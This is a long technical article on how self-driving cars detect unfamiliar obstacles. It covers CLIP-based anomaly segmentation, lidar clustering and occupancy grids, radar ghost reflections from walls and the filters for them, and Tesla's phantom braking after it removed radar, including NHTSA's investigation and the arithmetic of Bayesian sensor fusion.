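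Yan and Elger use CLIP to check suspected obstacles. Their method first finds the outline of the road, then any gaps inside it that the segmentation network did not classify as road. It uses CLIP to compare each gap with phrases for 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If CLIP's confidence in a known class exceeds 80%, the method discards the gap as familiar. Otherwise, it marks the gap as an unfamiliar obstacle.

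On the 30 practice images of the obstacle track, this raised average precision from 88.5% to 93.2% compared with the method it extends, and cut the share of clear road wrongly marked from 2.8% to 0.4%. The researchers also tried general phrases such as "something unusual in a driving scene". These made no difference on the obstacle track, but they raised average precision from 67% to 75% on Fishyscapes LostAndFound, a set of 100 images with small obstacles. The method still wrongly marked 11% of the normal pixels there, so its low error rate on the practice images did not carry over to this set.

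*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* (2025) labels every pixel directly with free-text classes, so it needs no alarm threshold, but the result depends on which phrases the developer supplies. SAFe carries a related risk because it searches the image for "road", "sidewalk", "terrain", "vegetation" and "sky", and resets the anomaly score in those regions to the lowest in the image. This correctly removes an alarm for a drawing on the road, but would also remove one for a flat piece of debris if the outline for "road" covered it.

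An object of a known class can still be dangerous if it is in the wrong place, such as a traffic cone in the middle of a lane. Mu and colleagues argue that most methods miss such cases because they rely too heavily on unusual textures. They trained LARAD on more than 6,000 images in which they had moved ordinary background objects onto the road. This improved detection of misplaced objects but weakened it for very small obstacles. On the Fishyscapes LostAndFound benchmark, LARAD's average precision was 77.8%, compared with 93.6% for PixOOD, a method that compares image features.

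They also consider methods that run several large models in sequence too slow to be practical in real time. One of these methods is OoDDINO, which has the lowest error rate in the table above. SAFe runs two image networks and a large segmentation model, so it probably has a similar problem.

Vision-language models can describe whole scenes as well as name objects. They take images and text as input and produce text, which a developer can feed into the software that plans the car's path. Such a model might recognise that a ladder is hanging loosely from a truck and infer that it could fall, even though the model has no class for loose ladders. The Waymo model trained with Google's Gemini, mentioned in the first section, does this for rare scenes.

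Ed Olson, chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility, told Tech Brew in 2026 that general vision software already handles odd sights fairly well, such as a pedestrian carrying a disco ball. He considers unusual behaviour harder, and argues that software has to reason about new cases because developers cannot collect an example of every one. The argument is plausible, but Olson sells such systems and the article gives no error rates. A model that can explain a scene may also take too long, or give an explanation that is fluent but wrong.

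### Detecting that a space is occupied

Lidar can detect an obstacle without any list of classes, because a mattress reflects laser light just as a car does. Lidar clustering software first removes the points on the ground and then groups the rest into objects. Li and colleagues used a method that draws a line between two points from neighbouring laser beams and measures the angle between that line and the longer beam. A large angle suggests one continuous surface, and a small angle two objects, one behind the other.

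Suppose two beams 0.33 degrees apart hit points 20 metres and 20.05 metres away. The points are about 11.5 centimetres apart sideways and 5 centimetres in depth, so the angle is about 66 degrees. If the second point is instead 22 metres away, the angle is about 3 degrees. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the method would join the first pair and separate the second.

Researchers can use CODA to compare this approach with ordinary detectors. It contains 1,500 scenes from three driving datasets, with 5,937 objects in 34 classes. Each object blocks or is about to block the car's path, and either belongs to an uncommon class or is an odd example of a common one. Most are traffic cones, barriers and similar equipment, and the rest include dogs and strollers.

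The researchers measured average recall, the share of objects found, averaged over increasingly strict requirements for how closely a detector's box must fit the object. In the main comparison, a detector got credit for any box in the right place, whatever its label. The best score was 12.8%, from a camera detector that scored 40.4% on ordinary driving images. A detector designed to report unknown objects scored only 8.3%. These results are from 2022 and are a poor guide to current detectors, but they show that older ones often missed unusual objects entirely rather than just misclassifying them.

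Two features of the test make the detectors look worse than they are. In the largest part of CODA, the researchers first removed objects that another detector recognised as common, so the remaining ones were difficult by design. The test also counts an object as missed if the detector's box fits it too poorly. In the part of CODA from the German dataset KITTI, the detector Faster R-CNN found 8% of large objects when the required overlap between box and object was 0.5, and 29% when it was 0.3.

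On the same images, clustering combined with camera-based filters found 45% of large objects at the stricter limit and 64% at the looser one. This was far better than the camera detector, but even at the looser limit it missed more than a third. Removing the ground also removes low objects. The researchers intended this to filter out tin cans and small branches, but it could also remove a low piece of metal.

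Occupancy prediction replaces the clusters with a grid. A neural network divides the space around the car into small cells and estimates the probability that each one is occupied, and often how its contents are moving. The grid can represent an overhanging load or an open car door, which a single box fits badly. But the network learns from recorded scenes, so it could still make errors on unusual shapes. It may also miss an object much smaller than a cell.

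Aurora described its version in 2021 under the name "No Measurement Left Behind". Its software first matches sensor readings to things it has learned to recognise, including exhaust, sensor errors and fixed scenery. It then marks any remaining readings as generic objects. If a generic object moves, the software tracks it and predicts its path without knowing its class. In the company's video, a box falls from a pickup truck, the software detects it, and the self-driving vehicle stops.

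The video shows that the method worked once. Aurora did not report how often the method misses such objects, how often it causes a stop for nothing or how far away it detects them. A falling box is also easier to detect than one already lying in the lane, because its movement separates it from the scenery. The software marks readings as a generic object only if it has not matched them to something else, so it will not mark an object whose readings it mistakes for exhaust.

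### Whether a car can simply avoid everything solid

Even a car that can detect any occupied space needs some ability to recognize objects in order to decide whether they are solid. Lidar shows only that something reflected light, and a plastic bag does that as well as a rock. The car can identify a bag drifting in the wind by its movement over several readings, but it may not be able to identify a wet bag lying on the road.

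Telling a bag from a rock matters more when the object is close. A car travelling at 13 metres per second that detects the object 40 metres ahead can stop by braking at 2.1 metres per second squared, so treating a bag as a rock does little harm. If the car detects the object at 15 metres, it would need to brake at 5.6 metres per second squared. Braking that hard is sensible for a rock, but for a bag it risks a rear-end collision for no benefit. A system that cannot tell the two apart will either brake hard needlessly for bags or occasionally hit a rock.

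To predict where a road user will go, the software needs more than their present position and speed. Suppose the car is 24 metres behind a cyclist riding near the kerb at 5 metres per second, and will catch up in three seconds. A tracker without classes would extend the cyclist's path in a straight line and predict a clear lane. But the cyclist could turn left into the lane in less than a second, and a glance over the shoulder or an outstretched arm may be the only warning. The software can use that warning only if it has recognised a person on a bicycle.

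The problem is worse when the cyclist is waiting at the kerb, because the car has no motion from which to predict a path. In an occupancy grid, the cyclist and a signpost beside them are both stationary objects. If the car assumes that either could move into the road, it will have to pass every signpost very slowly. If it treats both as fixed, as Uber's software did with objects labelled "other", it will be unprepared when the cyclist sets off.

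## Ghost objects in radar

Radar can detect a real pedestrian but report them walking where nobody is. This happens when the signal bounces off a wall on its way to the pedestrian or on its way back. Lidar is more reliable because, although a return may come from a harmless plastic bag, there is nearly always something at the place it indicates.

### Why walls act as mirrors

A typical car radar transmits at 77 gigahertz, which gives a wavelength of about 4 millimetres, thousands of times longer than that of visible light. Fog, rain and snow affect radar so little because of this long wavelength. But *The Radar Ghost Dataset* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2021) explains that many surfaces in traffic are also flat relative to the wavelength, so they reflect the signal like mirrors.

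A common rule of thumb, the Rayleigh criterion, treats a surface as smooth if its bumps are lower than

wavelength ÷ (8 × sine of the angle between ray and surface).

A surface reflects radar like a mirror if its bumps are small enough. For a radar signal that meets a wall at 19 degrees, the limit is about 1.5 millimetres, and smooth plaster, glass, car bodies and guardrails usually have smaller bumps than that. For visible light at the same angle, the limit is about 0.0002 millimetres, so a plastered wall scatters light in all directions and shows no reflection. Each bounce scatters some of the radar signal, so echoes that have bounced many times are weak, and the radar seldom reports them.

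### Three ghosts from one pedestrian

Suppose a radar at (0, 0) points along a street. A pedestrian is 20 metres ahead and 1 metre to the left, at (20, 1), and a long wall runs parallel to the street, 4 metres to the radar's left. The radar calculates distance as half the length of the signal's whole path, and direction from the angle at which the echo arrives.

If the signal bounces off the wall on the way out and again on the way back, the measurements are those of a person at the pedestrian's mirror position. The pedestrian is 3 metres in front of the wall, so the mirror position is 3 metres behind it, at (20, 7). The measured distance is

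√(20² + 7²) = 21.2 metres,

compared with √(20² + 1²) = 20.0 metres for the pedestrian. If the signal uses the wall in one direction only, half of the path is direct and half is reflected, so the measured distance is

(20.0 + 21.2) ÷ 2 = 20.6 metres.

*Ghost Target Identification by Analysis of the Doppler Distribution in Automotive Scenarios* (Roos, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2017) describes the same three paths for a vehicle beside a wall. The table lists the results for the pedestrian, with a name for each ghost.

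| Path of the signal | Name | Distance | Direction | Reported position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct both ways | Real pedestrian | 20.0 m | 2.9° | (20, 1) |
| Wall both ways | Two-way ghost | 21.2 m | 19.3° | (20, 7) |
| Direct out, wall back | Return ghost | 20.6 m | 19.3° | (19.5, 6.8) |
| Wall out, direct back | Outward ghost | 20.6 m | 2.9° | (20.6, 1.0) |

Two-way and return ghosts appear behind the wall because their echoes reach the radar from the wall's direction, and the measured distance is longer than the distance to the wall. An outward ghost appears just behind the real pedestrian, in the same direction. It is less likely to make the car respond to an empty place, but it can distort the estimate of the pedestrian's size and speed.

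A ghost that appears inside a building is harmless if the software has located the wall and rules out anyone walking through it. A ghost behind a guardrail or a parked truck is harder to dismiss because there may be another lane or a sidewalk there. The reflecting surface may also be missing from the radar data. Barriers and posts often return weaker echoes than cars, so the radar's noise filter may remove them, according to *PRED-RAG* (Karlsson and Kindlund, 2025), a master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden.

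A ghost can also seem to move into the car's path. If the pedestrian in the example walks away from the road towards the wall at 1.4 metres per second, the mirror image moves towards the road at the same speed. The radar measures almost no motion towards or away from the car for the real pedestrian, but it measures the two-way ghost approaching at about 0.5 metres per second.

### Why ghosts pass simple filters

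A radar normally discards any echo that is not clearly stronger than its surroundings. According to Kraus and colleagues, moving objects pass this filter more easily than stationary ones because their speed separates them from the background. The same is true of the ghosts of moving objects. Discarding echoes from stationary objects, a common way to avoid false braking, doesn't remove these ghosts.

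Waiting to see whether a detection persists helps filter out random noise, but not ghosts reflected off a long wall. As the pedestrian walks from 20 to 30 metres ahead, the point where the signal meets the wall moves from 11.4 to 17.1 metres ahead. Less than 6 metres of smooth wall can therefore sustain the ghost for about seven seconds, or 70 readings at ten a second. Throughout, the ghost moves smoothly at walking pace, and its Doppler speed matches the rate at which its distance changes.

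*Highway Vehicle Tracking with Multipath Radar Reflections*, a worked example from the engineering software company MathWorks, explains that trackers treat each detection as either a real object or randomly scattered noise. Ghosts behave like real objects, so a tracker is very likely to start tracking them.

### A dataset of staged ghosts

The Radar Ghost Dataset provides real measurements of this problem. Kraus and colleagues, from Mercedes-Benz and Ulm University, parked a car with two radars in its front bumper near reflecting surfaces, including building and garden walls, parked cars, a guardrail and a concrete kerb. A pedestrian or cyclist moved away along the surface until out of sight and then returned. The dataset has 111 labelled recordings from 21 scenes, totalling 71 minutes.

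Annotators labelled the radar points by hand, using lidar data, camera images and the person's position from satellite navigation. A software tool calculated where each wall would produce ghosts, much as in the example above. The annotators distinguished outward, return and two-way ghosts and put more complicated reflections in a separate category. When a person was very close to a wall, the annotators sometimes could not tell the kinds of ghost apart.

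About 100,000 of the 35 million radar points (0.3%) are ghosts. Most of the 35 million are background, and only about 600,000 come from real road users, so there is roughly one ghost point for every six points from real road users. This ratio doesn't show how common ghosts are on ordinary roads, because the researchers chose places that produce ghosts and kept the car still to make them last longer.

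They then tested two ways of detecting real and ghost road users. Both use PointNet++, a neural network that processes a set of points directly. One method classifies every point and then groups nearby points into objects using the clustering algorithm DBSCAN. The other, SGPN, learns which points belong to the same object. The table gives average precision (AP) in per cent, with pedestrians and cyclists combined. A detection counts as correct if its points overlap enough with the labelled object's points.

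| What the network learned to detect | Scored on | DBSCAN | SGPN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real road users only | Real road users | 86.9 | 87.0 |
| Real road users and ghosts | Real road users | 78.4 | 80.4 |
| Real road users and ghosts | All ghosts | 55.0 | 57.5 |
| Real road users and each kind of ghost | Outward ghosts | 49.3 | 54.6 |
| Real road users and each kind of ghost | Return ghosts | 44.6 | 50.8 |
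| Real road users and each kind of ghost | Two-way ghosts | 43.2 | 32.7 |

Two-way ghosts were the hardest to detect, perhaps because they most closely resemble a real person. Training on ghosts also lowered AP for real road users by 6 to 9 percentage points. The scores are more credible because the test scenes were not in the training data, but they don't measure detection of ghosts from a moving car.

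The network needed Doppler speed measurements to recognise ghosts. Without them, its F1 score for real road users fell from above 90% to about 60%, and its score for ghosts that return by the wall fell from 52–61% to below 5%. The network would therefore probably struggle with the ghost of someone who is standing still or walking across the radar's line of sight.

The researchers also tested how ghosts affect detectors trained only on real road users. Ghosts caused between 36% and 59% of all false detections, depending on the method and the classes. This seems to conflict with a study the same group published a year earlier. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Ghost Images in Automotive Radar* (Kraus, Scheiner and colleagues, 2020) used largely the same recordings and found that ghosts caused only 603 of 7,668 false detections, or 7.9%.

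Most of the difference comes from what the two studies counted. The 2020 study labelled only two-way ghosts, which caused between 3% and 7% of false detections in the later study, similar to the earlier figure. More than half of the false detections that the later study traced to ghosts were outward ghosts, which appear close behind a real person. In these recordings, detectors more often reported the same person twice than reported a ghost behind a wall. A duplicate half a metre further away would seldom change what the car does, so the total of up to 59% overstates the danger.

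### Comparing directions and speeds

Other methods use the geometry of the reflection instead of learning from labelled ghosts. Some radars can estimate both the direction in which a signal left and the direction from which it returned. For the real pedestrian in the example, both are 2.9 degrees. For a return or outward ghost, one is 2.9 degrees and the other 19.3, and the mismatch reveals the ghost. However, Karlsson and Kindlund point out that this check misses reflections for which the two directions match. The signal that produces a two-way ghost leaves and returns at 19.3 degrees, so the check does not detect the ghost.

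Noise makes the comparison harder because it can create false peaks in both estimates. Kweon and Monga (2026), in *Target Induced Angle Grid Regularized Estimation for Ghost Identification in Automotive Radar*, arrange signal strength in a grid, with one axis for the direction of departure and the other for the direction of arrival. Real objects lie on the diagonal, where the two are equal. A ghost that uses the wall once can appear off the diagonal only if there is a real object in one of its two directions. The method therefore penalises signal strength in each cell by a weight of

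1 ÷ (strength² of any object in the departure direction + strength² of any object in the arrival direction + a small constant).

Suppose the pedestrian has a strength of 1 at 2.9 degrees, there is no object at 19.3 degrees and the constant is 0.01. The weight for the ghost's cell is 1 ÷ 1.01, or about 1. A cell with no object in either direction has a weight of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 100, so the penalty suppresses false peaks there. Genuine ghosts stay visible, so the software can identify and remove them.

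In simulations with three objects and two ghosts of each, this method had an estimation error of 1.57, compared with 5.62 for an earlier method. It would need to be much faster for use in traffic, because each estimate took 1.2 seconds, while the radars in the Mercedes-Benz tests took a reading every 0.1 seconds. It also treats two-way ghosts as real objects because they lie on the diagonal.

To identify ghosts, Roos and colleagues compare the direction a vehicle points with the direction it seems to move. A high-resolution radar receives echoes from several parts of a vehicle. The software fits a rectangle to these echoes to estimate the vehicle's orientation, and uses their Doppler speeds to estimate its direction of motion. In a simulation of a vehicle driving straight, the two estimates were 74 and 76 degrees for the real vehicle, but 98 and 59 degrees for its ghost. The ghost's gap was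 larger when the vehicle was turning, but measuring that motion required two radars.

They show results only for return ghosts. A two-way ghost is an exact mirror image, in which orientation and motion change together, so the two estimates should agree and the method should miss the ghost. The method also depends on a good estimate of orientation. Karlsson and Kindlund warn that if the echoes don't outline the vehicle well, the rectangle can be so wrong that a real vehicle looks like a ghost. A pedestrian has no long, rigid outline to fit a rectangle to.

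### What 94% accuracy means

Karlsson and Kindlund designed their own method to detect two-way ghosts as well. For each suspicious object, it searches for a reflecting surface and a real object that together could explain it. In the example, the ghost at (20, 7) is 21.2 metres from the radar, and the line to it crosses the wall after 12.1 metres. That leaves 9.1 metres, so if this is a two-way ghost, the real object must be 9.1 metres from the point where the line crosses the wall. The pedestrian at (20, 1) is that distance from the point.

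Other objects at the same distance would also fit, since the angle of the surface is unknown. The software therefore calculates the speed the radar should measure for each combination and compares it with the actual measurement. If the two speeds are close enough, it classifies the object as a ghost. Dividing the surrounding space into a grid makes the search fast, and it takes about 7 milliseconds per radar scan on an ordinary computer.

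The method classified 94.43% of high-priority objects correctly, compared with 39.26% for an earlier method. High-priority objects were moving ones up to 50 metres ahead and within 14 metres to either side. All the data came from simulations of cars and trucks, without pedestrians or cyclists, and multiple reflections were the only disturbance in the radar data. The test also excluded any ghost whose real object the radar did not detect.

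The older method, used as the baseline, classified every high-priority object correctly on four simple scenes, but it found only 4.74% of the ghosts on the twelve more varied scenes behind the headline comparison. Karlsson and Kindlund had to choose its thresholds because its published description did not give them. The reported precision and recall imply that about 63% of the high-priority objects in the twelve scenes were ghosts. A method that called every object real would therefore have scored about 37%, close to the baseline, and one that called every object a ghost would have scored 63%.

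The same figures imply that the new method wrongly classified about 6% of the real high-priority objects as ghosts. Overall accuracy doesn't show this error separately, though it is the more dangerous kind if the software deletes objects classified as ghosts. Ghosts are likely to be much less common on real roads, so a filter would process far more real objects there for each ghost it removes.

According to Karlsson and Kindlund, the geometric search improved the method's accuracy far more than the speed comparison did. Most of the simulated vehicles drove at similar, constant speeds, so a real car could easily match the speed predicted for a ghost. In two of the worst scenes, a slow queue and a merge, a real car on the far side of a guardrail moved just like a reflection of the car ahead. The comparison might be more useful in traffic with more varied speeds, but slow queues are also common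 on real roads.

They used simulations partly because they believed that no public dataset contained labelled ghosts, but the Radar Ghost Dataset had been available since 2021. Although that dataset has only a stationary car and usually one road user at a time, testing on it could have shown how well the method works with real radar noise and with pedestrians.

### Imaging radar and automatic labels

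Imaging radars produce many more points than older models and also measure height. They are often called 4D radars because they measure distance, horizontal angle, vertical angle and speed. *4D Radar Perception Algorithms for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews methods for processing their data. Measuring height can expose a reflection from the road surface because it appears to lie below ground. Finer resolution may also separate a person from an outward ghost just behind them. But these radars work at similar wavelengths to older models, so walls and guardrails still act as mirrors.

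A neural network needs many labelled ghosts to learn from, and labelling them by hand is slow. In *Ghost Target Detection in 3D Radar Data*, Chamseddine, Rambach and colleagues used lidar to automatically label points from an imaging radar, which produced about 1,000 points per reading, compared with about 100 for some production radars. The software labelled a radar point real if lidar measured a surface within 1 metre of the point's distance. It labelled the point a ghost if lidar did not, or if there was no lidar measurement to compare.

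These labels matched human ones 93% of the time on a selection of hand-labelled readings. The network trained on them was best at removing ghosts behind large surfaces such as walls and buses. Data on the car's own speed and turning helped most, probably because the network could use it to work out which movement in the radar data came from the car itself.

However, lidar is an imperfect reference for radar. A radar signal can pass beneath a parked car and reach a person behind it whom lidar cannot detect. Automatic labelling would mark that person as a ghost, and the network could learn to remove detections of such people. Karlsson and Kindlund describe the opposite error. Lidar usually sits higher on the car than radar, so it may detect a real vehicle over a barrier that blocks the radar's direct view. If a radar ghost falls at the vehicle's position, the software labels the ghost as real.

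Comparing results across several readings can correct some mistakes. In the 2020 study, the network recognised a ghost in one reading, mistook it for a real road user in the next and recognised it again in the one after. Kraus and colleagues suggest that a tracker could suppress such brief errors. *Multipath Extended Target Tracking with Labeled Random Finite Sets* (2026) is more recent work on tracking objects despite multiple reflections.

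### When a filter removes a real person

A filter can mistake a real pedestrian for a reflection. Suppose two people walk at the same pace on opposite sides of a low fence, at (20, 1) and (20, 7), with the fence midway between them at 4 metres. The second person has the same position and speed as the first person's two-way ghost. If the filter deletes the second person, it will probably do so in every reading while they walk side by side, and the tracker cannot follow a person whose detections it never receives. If that person then steps over the fence, the car will have less warning.

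A filter meant to remove ghosts might also remove points from a real person who is close to a wall. A pedestrian half a metre in front of a wall has a two-way ghost half a metre behind the wall, only 1 metre from the real person. The radars in the Ghost Dataset had a resolution of 1.8 degrees, or about 1.3 metres at a distance of 40 metres, so they could not reliably separate the two by direction at that range.

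MathWorks tested a simple ghost filter on a simulated highway with barriers on both sides. The filter fits lines to stationary detections and treats a moving detection behind such a line as a ghost. It also checks for detections hidden behind other vehicles. It wrongly classified 9% of detections from real vehicles as ghosts, and it missed 3% of the ghosts caused by reflections off stationary surfaces and 18% of those caused by reflections off vehicles.

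The tracker still kept all four vehicles on its list after a short initial delay, because each vehicle produced many other detections. It also tracked one ghost as a real vehicle for about a second. The 9% loss was therefore tolerable for large vehicles in plain view, but a pedestrian returns far fewer points than a truck. A person behind a parked car would be even harder to track, because the filter removes detections that lie behind a reflecting surface, and any radar detection of that person would lie behind the car.

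In the 2020 study, a network trained to recognize both real road users and ghosts mislabeled 953 real points as ghosts, about 1% of the real points. A network trained to recognize only ghosts and background mislabeled 2,248, though it also found more ghosts. Training a network to recognize real road users as well as ghosts therefore seems to reduce this error, though the network misses more ghosts.

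Developers could also have the software keep suspected ghosts on its list with lower confidence, rather than delete them, and wait for support from a camera or lidar before braking hard. This would protect a real person only if another sensor also detected them.

In fact, a ghost may be the only evidence of a person hidden around a corner. If a building blocks the direct path but a wall across the street reflects the signal both ways, the radar can receive a two-way ghost without detecting the person directly. Kraus and colleagues describe earlier work by their group that used such reflections to locate hidden road users, with lidar to find the reflecting wall. Once the software knows the wall's position, it can reverse the mirror calculation. With a wall at 4 metres and a ghost at 7, the person is at

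2 × 4 − 7 = 1 metre.

The estimate of the wall's angle has to be accurate too. In the example, an error of 2 degrees would move the calculated position by about 0.6 metres. That is accurate enough to warn of someone approaching a corner, but perhaps not to decide whether they are on the kerb or in the road.

At 13 metres per second, each second of earlier warning gives the car 13 more metres to stop. But when the 2020 network was trained on both kinds of road user, only 53% of the points it labelled as ghosts were ghosts. A warning this unreliable could justify slowing down before a blind corner, but not an emergency stop. The car can slow down in response only if its software keeps the reflection, and a filter that deletes everything behind a wall would discard it.

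## Braking for obstacles that are not there

Phantom braking is braking for a hazard that does not exist. Shadows, bridges, wrong sensor settings and the radar ghosts that walls create can all cause it. In the best-documented case, complaints of sudden slowing rose after Tesla removed radar from two of its models in 2021.

### Why Tesla removed its radar

Fortune (2016) reported that Tesla planned to make radar the primary sensor of Autopilot, its driver-assistance system. By April 2021 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had reversed the plan. "When radar and vision disagree, which one do you believe?" he asked in a post quoted in CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk Shares A Bit More Detail About Tesla FSD’s Pure Vision* (2021). He answered that vision is much more precise, so Tesla would do better to improve it than to combine it with radar.

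Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot* (2021) quotes Musk's second argument, that cameras produce far more data per second than radar, so radar has to add enough useful information to justify the complexity of integrating it. Andrej Karpathy, who then led Tesla's AI work, similarly argued that the camera data had become so good that radar was no longer especially useful, according to InsideEVs.

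Tesla began delivering Model 3 and Model Y cars without radar in North America in May 2021. GearBrain's *Why Tesla is now shipping cars without radar sensors for Autopilot* reported that the Model S, the Model X and cars for other markets kept it for the time being. CarAdvice's *Elon Musk overruled Tesla engineers on removing high-tech radars* later relayed a Washington Post account that Musk had gone against his engineers and that Tesla had also disabled radars in cars already on the road.

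Krisher (2021) reported that Consumer Reports withdrew its "Top Pick" status from the cars without radar and that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, planned to remove its own top rating. They acted about a month after the change, too early for a crash record, so their decisions are weak evidence of how well the cameras worked.

Musk's argument about complexity is stronger than his argument about disagreement, since a sensor that is often wrong may take more engineering effort than it is worth. Removing the radar ends the disagreement without showing which sensor was right, and if the car then mistakes a shadow in the camera image for an obstacle, it has no other sensor to check against. Musk was still making the argument about disagreement in August 2025, when, according to Electrek (2025), he said that lidar and radar reduce safety because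 the car cannot tell which sensor to trust.

### What the complaints can show about radar

The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 16 February 2022. Its opening document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), counted 354 complaints in the previous nine months about Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. That period goes back to May 2021, when Tesla began delivering cars without radar.

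The agency closed the investigation on 29 June 2026, and Quartz (2026) reported the closure on 2 July. By then it covered 695,000 cars. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), describes a typical complaint. While the software controlled the speed on a highway, the car slowed by 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, with no vehicle ahead in its lane. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and no car stopped completely or left its lane.

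NHTSA identified no crashes. Simple arithmetic makes that plausible. Suppose a car travelling at 70 mph loses 15 mph, or 6.7 metres per second, evenly over two seconds. A car behind that keeps its speed gains

½ × 6.7 × 2 = 6.7 metres.

At that speed, a driver following two seconds behind is 63 metres back and has plenty of room left, while one following at 10 metres has about 3 metres left. The result also depends on a driver cancelling the braking.

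Some of the braking was certainly false. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE22-002-02* (2024), a letter to Tesla, asked for details of 148 video clips "determined to be false positive slowdowns", apparently from one of Tesla's own investigations. The total number of false slowdowns is less clear. The closing document lists 1,182 complaints to NHTSA and 25,731 reports to Tesla, or 25,900 excluding duplicates. It then gives 45 incidents for 2024, 19 for 2025 and 3 for the first part of 2026, but does not specify whether those figures include reports to Tesla.

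On the cause, NHTSA wrote only that Tesla's data "exhibited some behavior that aligned with" the switch from radar and cameras to cameras alone. The agency noted that complaints also coincided with a 2021 Tesla recall (number 21V846), press coverage of the problem, and the opening of its own investigation. Tesla also released two software updates, in February and March 2022, that targeted unexpected slowing.

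Complaint counts seem to track publicity at least as closely as they track the braking. The closing document lists 99 complaints by the end of 2021 and 314 by 16 February 2022. The opening document lists 354 for that same day, and the closing document gives no reason for the difference. By May, after both updates, NHTSA had received 758, according to IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. If the updates worked, many of these complaints were probably about older incidents that drivers had not previously thought worth reporting.

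A better test would compare false braking per mile in cars with and without radar over the same months. The Model S and Model X could have provided a comparison in 2021, but the investigation did not include them. In 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for data on a comparison group of newer Model 3 and Model Y cars. Those had no radar either, so the data could show whether later software was better but not what radar had contributed.

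The later decline in complaints is more informative, because Tesla did not put radar back into these cars. Some drivers may have become used to the braking or given up reporting it, but a fall to three complaints makes it likely that software greatly reduced the problem. Radar therefore does not seem necessary to keep phantom braking rare. The cars may now miss more real obstacles, as they would if Tesla had simply raised the detection threshold, but an investigation of false braking could not determine whether they do.

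NHTSA cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" when it closed the case, but added that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

### Weighing a radar report against a camera report

Sensor fusion can weigh each sensor's report by how much evidence it provides, so the software does not have to believe one sensor and ignore the other, as Musk's question implies. The usual measure of that evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is how often a sensor gives a certain report when an obstacle is present, divided by how often it gives the same report when the road is clear.

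Suppose a radar and a camera each detect 90% of real obstacles and falsely detect one on 0.9% of clear stretches of road. A detection by either sensor has a likelihood ratio of 90 ÷ 0.9, or 100. If the camera detects nothing, the ratio is 10% (the obstacles it misses) divided by 99.1% (the clear stretches it correctly identifies), or about 0.1.

Bayes' rule then needs only multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio of each report

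If one stretch of road in 10,000 has an obstacle, the odds start at about 1 to 10,000.

| Evidence | Calculation | Odds of an obstacle | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 to 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Radar report only | 0.0001 × 100 | 1 to 100 | 1% |
| Radar report, camera confirms | 0.0001 × 100 × 100 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Radar report, camera reports nothing | 0.0001 × 100 × 0.1 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |

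The calculated probability that the obstacle is real is 0.1% when the sensors disagree, which is too low for hard braking, and 50% when they agree. In a car with only a camera, the same camera report would give a probability of 1%, and the car would need more frames or a much better camera to reach 50%.

In some cases, the calculation also supports Musk's argument about complexity. If the radar gave a false report on 30% of clear stretches, its ratio would be 3, so its report would only triple the odds that an obstacle was there.

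The result for a camera that reports nothing depends on what the object is. The ratio of 0.1 assumes that the camera detects 90% of obstacles, which may be true of cars and pedestrians but not of an object that its network never learned. Suppose it detects only 5% of such objects. The ratio is then

95% ÷ 99.1% = 0.96,

and multiplying by 0.96 leaves the probability at about 1%, almost where the radar report alone had put it. For an unfamiliar object, the absence of a camera report is close to no evidence at all.

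Software cannot know in advance which kind of object it faces, so it has to use an average. Suppose a third of the obstacles on the road are of unfamiliar kinds. The camera then misses 38% of all obstacles, the ratio is 0.39 and the probability is about 0.4%, four times the figure in the table. And if there is an obstacle despite the camera's missing report, the chance that it is an unfamiliar one is

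(⅓ × 95%) ÷ 38% = 83%.

A fusion rule that requires the camera to confirm every radar report prevents many false stops. However, the real obstacles it discards will mostly be mattresses, fallen loads and other objects unlike those in the training data.

As in late fusion, the multiplication is valid only if the sensors' errors are independent. But a steel bridge can mislead both sensors by returning a strong radar echo and casting a dark shadow that the camera misreads. If the camera's false reports were ten times as frequent under bridges that had already misled the radar, the camera's ratio would fall from 100 to 10, and the probability of a real obstacle when both sensors agreed would be only about 9%.

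### Why older radars ignored stopped vehicles

Long before Tesla's change, makers of driver assistance systems dealt with false radar detections more crudely, by programming the software to discard most echoes from stationary objects.

The reason lies in what an older radar measures. Suppose a car drives at 30 metres per second towards a truck that has stopped 100 metres ahead, under a bridge whose deck is 4.5 metres higher than the radar. The radar measures the truck approaching at 30 metres per second. The bridge is 2.6 degrees above the direction of travel, so it approaches at

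30 × cosine of 2.6° = 29.97 metres per second.

The difference is too small for a typical car radar to measure. Older radars also could not measure height, so the truck and the bridge looked nearly the same. A moving car is much easier to pick out. If it is driving ahead at 25 metres per second, it approaches at only 5 metres per second, and nothing fixed to the ground approaches that slowly.

Bridges, overhead signs, guardrails and metal covers in the road are also far more common than stopped vehicles. If a car passes 100 of them an hour and meets a stopped vehicle in its lane once in 100 hours, only about one in 10,000 stationary radar echoes comes from a vehicle. A system that braked for every echo would be unusable, while one that ignored them all would miss one stopped vehicle every 100 hours, and its makers expected the driver to brake then. Many systems made an exception for vehicles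 that the radar had already tracked while they were moving, so they could follow a car to a standstill in a queue.

This exception did not cover a vehicle that had stopped before it came into range. In some cases it also did not cover a truck crossing the road at a right angle, because the truck's Doppler speed can be nearly the same as the road's.

Several Tesla crashes fit this pattern. *Savvy* (2024), a paper on safer designs for self-driving cars, suggests that before one crash into a stationary truck, cruise control may have detected the truck too late, or detected it and ignored it. In another crash, the NTSB reported that the car's system did not identify a truck crossing its path, so it gave no warning and did not brake. In a third, a Model X in California sped up in the three seconds before it hit a damaged crash barrier, and its driver died. None of these accounts establishes that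 a filter for stationary objects was responsible, and the cars' cameras also failed to prevent the crashes.

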